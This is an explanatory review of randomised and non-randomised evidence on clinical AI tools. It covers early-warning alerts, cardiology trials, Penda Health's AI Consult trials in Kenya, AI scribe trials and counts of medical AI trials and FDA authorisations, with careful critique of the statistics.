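The way Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths may explain some of it. Their analysis followed each patient only until the first event, which could be death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If a patient had an unplanned transfer and died two days later, only the transfer counted. The 181 and 265 deaths include only patients whose first event was death, so the headline figure is not a comparison of all deaths in hospital.

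This matters because the icon seems to have increased transfers. Taking the adjusted hazard ratios at face value, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more unplanned transfers than expected. If all the extra transferred patients had died in intensive care, which is very unlikely, the tool would have saved nobody. If one in five had died, it would still have saved about 80 people. But deaths after other first events are also missing from both groups, and a full count could move the result in either direction.

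A second problem is that the analysis excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to comfort care before any of these events. Staff often write such orders during the hospital stay. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss one sooner, and a patient likely to die would then be left out of the CONCERN group's figures. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that such exclusions were equally common in both groups, or repeat the analysis with those patients included.

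By chance, the control group also had more intensive-care units (12 against nine), where patients are more likely to die. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, which should correct for most of this imbalance. The researchers had planned an additional analysis by unit but dropped it because so many patients moved between units. Instead, they assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This is a sensible solution, but it makes the result depend more on the statistical model and less on the randomisation.

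The trial's protocol allowed a new version of the model every three months, but an interim check found no need for one, so the result applies to a single version.

CONCERN may still work. A randomised trial in four hospitals found a large effect on an outcome that matters, which is stronger evidence than most early-warning tools have. A second trial that counted every death among all patients on the randomised units would show how much of the effect is real.

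### Early-warning claims without randomisation

Many other claims that these tools save lives come from non-randomised comparisons. Rossetti and colleagues cite TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, among the earlier systems that improved outcomes. The evidence for TREWS comes from comparing patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. The tool raised an alert for both groups, so the comparison is between prompt and slow responses to the alert.

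An alert that does nothing can look good in such a comparison. Suppose that it correctly flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. In 600 of them the signs are typical and 10% die, while in the other 400 the signs are confusing and 20% die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases, but only 40% of the confusing ones:

| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Total | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
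| Confirmed quickly | 480 | 160 | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Not confirmed quickly | 120 | 240 | 360 | 60 | 16.7% |

The death rate is a quarter lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, even though the alert prevented no deaths. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, a useful alert will look useless or even harmful. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as age and blood pressure, but not for whatever made a case confusing to the doctor.

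The evidence for COMPOSER, another sepsis alert, comes from a before-and-after study in emergency departments. This design avoids comparing clinicians who responded promptly with those who responded slowly, because it counts every patient in the later period, whether or not anyone responded to the alert. But other changes between the two periods could affect the results, and the alert itself can distort the comparison by changing who is diagnosed with sepsis. If it leads doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with sepsis will fall even if the same number of people die.

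Some reported effects are very large. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital and linked an AI early-warning programme to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a composite of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that the death rate among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with an alert built into the record system.

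The second study's percentages amount to a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the reported fall was 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. So part of the raw difference seems to have come from who the patients were, not from the alert. The adjustment could only account for differences captured in the records, and unrecorded differences may have contributed too.

Non-randomised studies are still useful for deciding which tools deserve a randomised trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) reports a non-randomised trial of a Korean tool that predicts cardiac arrests on general wards. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping team, is the protocol for a stepped-wedge randomised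 trial. Staff of the company VUNO worked on both papers.

### Trials in heart disease and stroke

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials of AI tools in cardiology, published between 2017 and 2026. Most tested tools for clinicians, though a few tested apps or phone calls for patients. In 22 trials (71%), the tool significantly improved the primary outcome.

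Most of those outcomes were process measures. All six trials that timed a procedure found that AI made it faster. In one Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, software that read electrocardiograms cut 14 minutes from the time between a heart-attack patient's arrival and the opening of the blocked artery. Faster treatment of a heart attack very probably helps the patient. Many other process measures, such as the number of scans a technician completes in a day, have a much weaker link to health.

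Only three of the 31 trials had what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical endpoint as their primary outcome, and the AI group did significantly better in all three:

- deaths within 90 days, in the trial of electrocardiogram warnings
- new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months, in a Chinese trial of decision support for 21,603 stroke patients (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93)
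- return of an irregular heartbeat within a year, in a trial of AI-guided heart procedures on 357 patients (hazard ratio 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.57)

These results are good, but three successes are few, and trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. The usual problems were that staff or patients knew who had the tool and that this knowledge could have affected how people measured the outcomes.

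In a meta-analysis, Ong and colleagues combined the results of three trials of decision support based on medical images into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise trials. They found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and deaths (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96), or about 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one trial.

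The combined result is less fragile than that suggests, because the Chinese stroke trial supplied more than nine-tenths of the patients and its result is significant on its own. The method that Ong and colleagues used makes the confidence interval much wider when only two trials remain, so dropping even a small trial can remove significance. The main weakness is that the combined figure comes largely from one trial of stroke patients in one country, so it provides little evidence about AI tools for other heart patients.

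The review's 1,685,717 patients are just as unevenly distributed, with 92% in a single British trial. Researchers introduced AI stethoscopes, which analyse the heart's sounds and electrical activity, into routine care and trained staff to use them. They found no significant difference in new diagnoses of heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The other three trials of AI-read electrocardiograms for heart failure gave a combined estimate of 36% more diagnoses, on the border of significance (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.85). The British trial tested the effect of supplying the stethoscopes and training staff, so patients whose doctors didn't use them would have diluted that effect.

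## Live trials of language models in consultations and note-writing

Two randomised comparisons have tested AI Consult, the language-model tool that comments on clinical officers' notes, in live care. Both took place at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, with more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Officers with the tool made fewer errors in the earlier study, but the later one didn't show that patients did better when their officers had it.

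### How AI Consult works

The tool runs in the background of the electronic record. Whenever an officer finishes one of five parts (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far except the patient's name. It adds a prompt with facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of what counts as green, yellow or red. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

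In the system described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the officer sees a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The officer can open or ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, even if they leave the plan unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

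Many of Penda's design choices were meant to reduce under-reliance. An earlier version worked only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed that threshold to stop officers from ignoring them. It preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice is hard to act on.

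AI Consult comments only on what the officer has already written, which may protect against over-reliance. The chatbot in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is used to prepare for a specialist visit, before the doctor has formed a view.

### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues work at Penda and OpenAI, except for one who works for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for their study and took part in the analysis. They call it a quality improvement study, but it was also a cluster-randomised live trial, because Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to get AI Consult. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it handled about 40,000 of the visits at 15 clinics.

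A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the last seven weeks. The shares of visits in this table are worked out from the published reductions:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
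|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% | 50% |

Even with AI Consult, the graders found a treatment error in about half of visits. They were strict, and could mark a plan down for omitting advice to the patient as well as for a wrong drug. They also often disagreed. When two physicians judged whether the treatment in the same visit contained an error, their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

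Random disagreement of this kind makes a real difference harder to detect, so it can't easily explain the result. Longer notes are a more serious problem. By the end of the study, the median clinical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a grader can't tell whether the officer asked. Some of the reduction in errors, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from officers recording more of what they already did.

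Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. One explanation they offer is that officers had revised their notes in response to a language model, so another language model was likely to approve of the revisions. This is a reason to keep human graders in trials of language models.

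#### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the record was still red. It also ran AI Consult silently for the control group to count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, which suggests that clinicians with the tool were missing or ignoring many of its most serious warnings.

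Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them good, and began pressing clinicians to use them. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

In the first month, before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1), compared with 12.7% afterwards. The campaign may not account for the whole difference, because Penda was also changing the prompts and speeding up the software during that month. But a clinic that installed the same software without coaching could easily benefit less.

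#### How the patients did

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients in each group gave no answer.

About half of treatment plans contained an error, yet only about 4% of patients still felt unwell. Alastair Denniston, one of the later trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Reducing errors by an eighth would therefore change the short-term outcome for very few patients.

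### The trial of patient outcomes

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and officer, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failures.

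#### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly more treatment failures with the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 means fewer. In news reports, WEMU gave the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not significant, and the University of Birmingham gave only the raw 2.2% and 2.0%.

The two figures can differ this much because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Umoja 1, the second largest, the numbers were 310 and 723. The researchers did not publish the number of failures at each clinic, so this table uses invented failures for two clinics with roughly those numbers of patients:

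| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,300 (2.5%) | 26 of 1,100 (2.4%) |

Patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but slightly worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic where failures are common. This is Simpson's paradox. The odds ratio for the bottom row is 1.08, the same as in the real trial. Comparing patients only within each clinic, then combining the two comparisons, gives an odds ratio of about 0.73.

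The trial's statistical model made a similar adjustment for all 16 clinics. It also accounted for differences between officers, so that one officer with many patients and many failures would not dominate the result. The adjusted figure is better because a clinic's usual failure rate is unrelated to which of its officers got the tool. Adding the patient's age, diagnosis and other details to the model moved the odds ratio a little further, to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.03).

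The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems. Most clinics had too few failures to give a reliable estimate alone, so the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and when that average favours the tool, most of the clinic estimates will too.

Randomising clinicians within each clinic would have made the result less dependent on the statistical model. Korom and colleagues did this, assigning half of each clinic's clinicians to each group. The later trial randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and its published methods don't mention balancing the groups by clinic. Because Penda's clinicians can work at more than one clinic, some imbalance would have remained, but probably not as much as 1,088 patients against 401.

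#### Better notes, similar prescribing

The clearest benefit was in the visit records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and completeness of the note (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27).

The researchers also checked specific decisions, where they found no such improvement:

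| Decision | With AI Consult | Without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients treated correctly with, or correctly not given, antibiotics | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Assessed young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

The samples are small, with only 315 feverish patients in the first row, so the tool may have improved such decisions somewhat. But all three intervals exclude 1.71, the odds ratio for treatment plans. Either AI Consult helped mainly with other conditions or it improved the notes more than the care, and the grades alone aren't enough to tell which.

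#### The red alerts

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

Officers rejected only 232 of the alerts outright, so they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 decisions that the experts called unjustified. The experts evidently often considered partial compliance inadequate. An officer might, for example, stop an unnecessary drug but not order the test that the tool had also suggested. This kind of under-reliance is easy to miss in a count of accepted and rejected alerts.

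Reviewing red alerts can't show how often the tool rated a bad plan green. In the earlier study, the physicians grading the visits found a treatment error in 68.1% of those where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green. The colours are informative, but an officer who took green to mean that the plan was sound would often be wrong, at least by those graders' standards.

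#### Safety and cost

Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). The interval ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds to a 94% increase.

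The claim in the trial's abstract that the tool "was safe" is stronger than these numbers can support. If none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of patients). Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean about 250 serious harms annually. The true number may well be zero, and the tool may prevent more harm than it causes, but the trial was too small to tell.

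In the earlier study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, two of which involved deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the control group. AI Consult had produced red alerts, but nobody could see them. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the AI group after the tool had recommended giving oxygen, at a time when red alerts did not display reliably. Korom and colleagues think that following the tool's advice could have prevented both deaths. They found no report in which its advice had caused harm, but staff may not have noticed or reported every such case.

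GPT-4o cost an average of 4 cents per patient in the later trial. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and if that is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in language model fees. This excludes other software, training, and the officers' time, which could easily cost more than 4 cents per patient. In the earlier study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

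Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), a saving of nearly four times the model's fee. Officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of feverish patients, so those using the AI may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data and compared several kinds of drug, so the saving needs to be confirmed before anyone budgets for it.

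#### What may have hidden a benefit

The trial's control group may have been contaminated from the start because the trial came so soon after the earlier study. During that study, the share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. This suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid errors before the tool pointed them out. If the new randomisation ignored earlier group assignments, about half of the control officers would have just spent up to 11 weeks using the tool. The trial lists officers talking to one another as a limitation, but doesn't mention this earlier exposure.

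Penda may also have put less pressure on officers to use the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow its advice, because the researchers wanted to see what effect the tool would have in routine care. The trial therefore tested AI Consult without the campaign that accompanied the best results in the earlier study.

The definition of treatment failure could also have made the tool look less effective than it was. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may go elsewhere, or come back, if they don't get one. The later trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a failure, so an officer who rightly refused an antibiotic might have raised the failure rate. This explanation is speculative, because the comparison was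 not randomised and the two groups may have had different illnesses.

Penda's care was also unusually good to begin with. According to Korom and colleagues, older automatic reminders and other efforts had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics with worse care have more errors to prevent, but they may lack the laboratory tests, medicines and coaching needed to follow the tool's advice, so it would not necessarily help more there.

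### AI scribes

Scribes are mainly meant to save clinicians time and effort, so their trials can be much smaller than trials of patient outcomes. Three randomised trials have tested scribes in the United States, at the University of California, Los Angeles (Paul Lukac and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025), the University of Wisconsin (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Duke University (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, *Comparing ambient scribes*, 2026).

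| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 160 |
| Scribes | Microsoft DAX and Nabla | Abridge | Two, called A and B |
| Comparison | Each scribe against usual note-writing | Stepped-wedge, with three groups starting six weeks apart | Each scribe against the other |
| Use | DAX in 33.5% of visits, Nabla in 29.5% | Median of 71% of notes | Not given in the abstract |
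| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per day | About 3 minutes less per day with B than with A |
| Burnout | Somewhat lower with both | Lower | No meaningful difference between A and B |

#### Time

The scribes saved a modest amount of time at UCLA, partly because physicians used them in only about a third of visits. Nabla reduced average time on notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). If it saved no time in visits where physicians didn't use it, they spent about 32% less time on the notes it drafted. The saving per note might be smaller if physicians used it in every visit, because they probably used it where they expected it to help most.

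Physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla, so low use can't explain why DAX did worse. DAX's estimated saving was 1.7%, with a confidence interval from a saving of 9.4% to an increase of 5.9%. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the same paper, compares the two products directly and finds that Nabla users spent 7.8% less time on notes than DAX users, a difference that is only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 15.5). The Duke trial also found a difference between products, but its abstract doesn't name them, which makes the result less useful to a hospital choosing between suppliers.

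The Wisconsin clinicians used their scribe far more. They had to be willing to use it, complete training and see at least 20 patients a week, so they were probably keener than average. They saved 0.34 hours of note-writing per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43). A reduction in work outside normal hours was less certain, because it was no longer significant once Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations, which they considered data-processing errors. In the Duke trial, after-hours work did not differ meaningfully between the two products.

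Non-randomised evidence suggests a saving of similar size. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes spent about 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than 6,770 colleagues who didn't.

#### Burnout

In the UCLA trial, physicians with either scribe reported lower task load, less exhaustion and a better working life than the control group. The improvements were 6% to 10% of each scale's full range. For Nabla, the confidence intervals for task load and exhaustion just included zero.

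In the Wisconsin trial, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and professional fulfilment rose by a non-significant 0.14 points, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. Both were primary outcomes, so the researchers split the usual 5% significance threshold between them.

Time saved doesn't seem to explain much of the effect on burnout. At UCLA, physicians with DAX saved no measurable time but reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham likewise thinks the modest time savings there are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Writing a note from memory may be more tiring than correcting a draft, even if both take the same time. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they felt less stressed and could pay more attention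 to patients.

But these clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout is measured by asking them how they feel. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians who gave interviews said they would be disappointed, or might leave, if they lost the software. People who want to keep a tool have a reason to report that it helps. The UCLA control group had volunteered for a trial of scribes and then had to go without one for two months. It would be useful to also measure outcomes that don't depend on clinicians' own reports, such as resignations or sick leave.

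The Duke trial provides much weaker evidence on burnout than its randomised design suggests, because every clinician in it had a scribe. The randomisation supports only the comparison between the two products, and the fall in burnout is a before-and-after result. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both scribes effectively reduced burnout. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, also counts the trial alongside the other two as randomised evidence that scribes reduce burnout.

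*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, another before-and-after comparison, reports 74% lower odds of burnout after 30 days with a scribe. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, which is a 41% fall in the odds. The 74% figure probably comes from a statistical model that estimates the change for an individual clinician instead of for the whole group. The fall of 13 percentage points is easier to interpret, but nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the scribe.

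*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, included 13 studies of AI scribes but identified only two of them as high-quality randomised trials. Its prediction interval for burnout, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, included the possibility of no benefit. Even if scribes reduce burnout on average, a particular hospital might see no improvement, depending on the product and how often its doctors use it.

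#### Errors

Scribe trials have measured errors much less carefully than time. At UCLA, physicians reported how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average was close to "occasionally" for both products. There was one mild adverse event. But physicians can report only the mistakes they notice, and omissions are especially hard to notice in a fluent note.

The trial produced enough notes for a better test of whether scribes add serious omissions. The two scribes together drafted about 15,000 notes, and the control group had about 24,000 visits, based on the total of 72,000 visits in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. In the earlier invented example, 12,000 notes in each group were enough to show that a scribe added less than one percentage point of serious omissions. Clustering by physician would raise the number of notes needed,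 and comparing them with recordings of the visits would be slow and expensive. But checking even a random sample of a few hundred notes this way would be more informative than physicians' impressions.

Afshar and Baumann used a language model to grade 7,966 notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57. The standard deviation for accuracy was 0.93, so some notes must have scored far below the average, and these matter most for safety. They also did not compare the grades with those of notes clinicians wrote themselves, which contain errors too. A pilot trial in Japan, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, did make that comparison. Notes that a language model drafted and clinicians checked were better than notes written by clinicians alone, and no less accurate.

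A supplier can also change a scribe without telling the hospital. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, so they tracked measures such as documentation time over rolling two-week periods and investigated sudden changes. This could detect an update that makes notes take longer to finish, but it would miss one that makes the scribe leave out more symptoms, unless doctors noticed and spent longer correcting the notes.

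Sucharitrak argues that AI often moves work instead of removing it, from writing to checking and possibly from doctors to nurses and assistants. The three American trials could detect some of the extra checking, because it takes up the time of the clinicians they studied. They were not designed to measure anyone else's workload, such as that of a nurse who has to phone a patient because the note left out the dose.

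## How much trial evidence exists when a tool is deployed

In broad reviews since 2021, reviewers have counted from 39 to 86 randomised trials of medical AI. By the end of June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised AI-enabled medical devices 1,614 times. Few of those devices went through a randomised trial first, and some of the most widely used AI tools, including scribes, reached clinics without FDA authorisation.

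### Counting the trials

The earliest broad reviews now mainly show how new these trials are. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, searched up to July 2021 and found 39 trials, 26 of them from the previous 18 months. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, searched up to October 2021 and found 41. A 2021 review, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, found 65, but 37 of those tested traditional statistical tools.

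*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest general count, from October 2026. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) gives one for primary care alone.

| Review | Searched up to | Trials | At a single centre | Positive main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
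| Lam and colleagues | July 2021 | 39 | 23 (59%) | 30 (77%) |
| Plana and colleagues | October 2021 | 41 | 21 (51%) | Not given |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 86 | About 60% | About 80% |
| Zhong and colleagues (primary care) | November 2024 | 19 | Not given | 11 (58%) |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | January 2026 | 54 | Not given | 40 (74%) |

The totals don't measure growth over time, because each team had its own rules for which trials to include. Ceccarelli and colleagues, for example, left out studies done purely in radiology departments or laboratories, which helps explain why they found fewer trials than Han and colleagues found more than two years earlier. Adding the totals would count many trials more than once, because they appear in several reviews.

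Many of the trials also had no clinician in the loop. In the newest review, 22 of the 54 trials tested conversational tools, many of which coach patients directly. Ten of the 19 primary care trials tested decision support for clinicians.

Trials of generative AI are numerous but small. Ko and colleagues found 73, with a median of 100 participants. The largest had 2,671, so they can't have included the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which had 9,691 patients.

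The number of trials that measured patients' health depends on how reviewers define a health outcome. Plana and colleagues classed the outcomes of 34 of their 41 trials (83%) as clinical, but they included the detection of polyps. Lam and colleagues report that 21 of their 30 successful trials improved a "clinically relevant" outcome, which could be a further test or a change of treatment. Stricter definitions reduce the share to about one in ten. Ong and colleagues found three trials of 31 in their cardiology review, and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found three among 34 registered trials of FDA-authorised devices.

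Most of the early trials were too small to measure effects on deaths. In the review by Plana and colleagues, the median trial had 294 participants and the largest had 2,488. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 16% would take about 2,900.

The quality of the trials was also uneven. Zah and colleagues note that only 20.5% of the trials reviewed by Lam and colleagues had a low risk of bias. Plana and colleagues checked 41 trials against 11 CONSORT-AI criteria and found that none met all of them, though many of the trials predate the guideline. Journals could do more to enforce it, since only three of the 52 covered by *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* explicitly endorsed or required it.

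### Trials that never report

A success rate of 74% to 80% is high for any kind of medical trial, partly because many of these trials used an easy comparison. In 12 of the 54 trials in the newest review, the control group got no treatment or was put on a waiting list.

Publication bias may explain another part. Suppose researchers finish 100 trials and half have positive results. If they publish 60% of the positive trials but only 20% of the rest, journals will contain 30 positive trials and 10 others. A reviewer will then find that 75% of published trials were positive, although only 50% of all the trials were.

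Maru (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, followed up 74 randomised trials that had finished before 2021 and were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register. Within three years of finishing, 27 of them (36%) had reported results there or in a journal. The invented example, in which researchers publish 40 of their 100 trials, uses a slightly higher rate.

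The results of the 47 unreported trials are unknown. If 20 of the 27 reported trials were positive, which would match the 74% in the newest review, the share of positive trials among all 74 could be from 27% (if none of the unreported trials were positive) to 91% (if all of them were). The true figure is probably well inside that range, but it can't be determined from the published trials alone.

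Maru's count misses journal articles that don't print the trial's registration number, and it leaves out preprints. It also includes studies that used AI only to analyse data. AI researchers may be no worse at publishing than other medical researchers. Of the 74 randomised trials, 31% reached a journal within three years, the same share that Maru quotes from a 2003 study of trials of all kinds at a Spanish hospital.

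Published trials can also leave out unwelcome results. EASE's *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (2025) summarises a study that compared journal articles on clinical AI with the trials' entries in public registers. The researchers found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases, and they called the under-reporting of adverse events alarming. A reader can make this comparison only if the article gives a registration number, and 1,863 of the 28,248 publications did. (Many of the rest were presumably not trials.)

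Among the randomised trials in Maru's data that reached a journal, the median time from the end of data collection to publication was 357 days. For AI studies of all kinds, it was 407 days. These medians exclude unpublished studies. Fewer than a third of the 74 older trials reached a journal within three years, so a typical finished trial either takes longer than that or never appears in a journal.

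The Kenyan trial's results came out a little faster than the median. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* gives 16 July 2025 as the last day of enrolment, and the results were released in June 2026, almost 11 months after the last follow-up. The final results of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, came at least three years after the last enrolment, mostly because interval cancers take so long to count.

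### Evidence behind authorised devices

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has three figures that people often quote side by side, although each counts something different.

There were 536 papers in 2025 on prospective trials of AI for medical imaging, up from 417 in 2024. "Prospective" means that researchers collected new data instead of using old records. These trials need not be randomised, and they can include silent running, where clinicians don't see the tool's output. The 536 papers therefore can't be compared directly with the 54 randomised trials in the newest review.

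By December 2025, there had been 1,357 authorisations of AI-enabled medical devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 by June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. (Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 is 258, but it only runs to September.) Because a new version of an old product can need another authorisation, there are fewer devices than authorisations. Alshahrani estimates that the 1,614 entries represent about 1,195 distinct devices.

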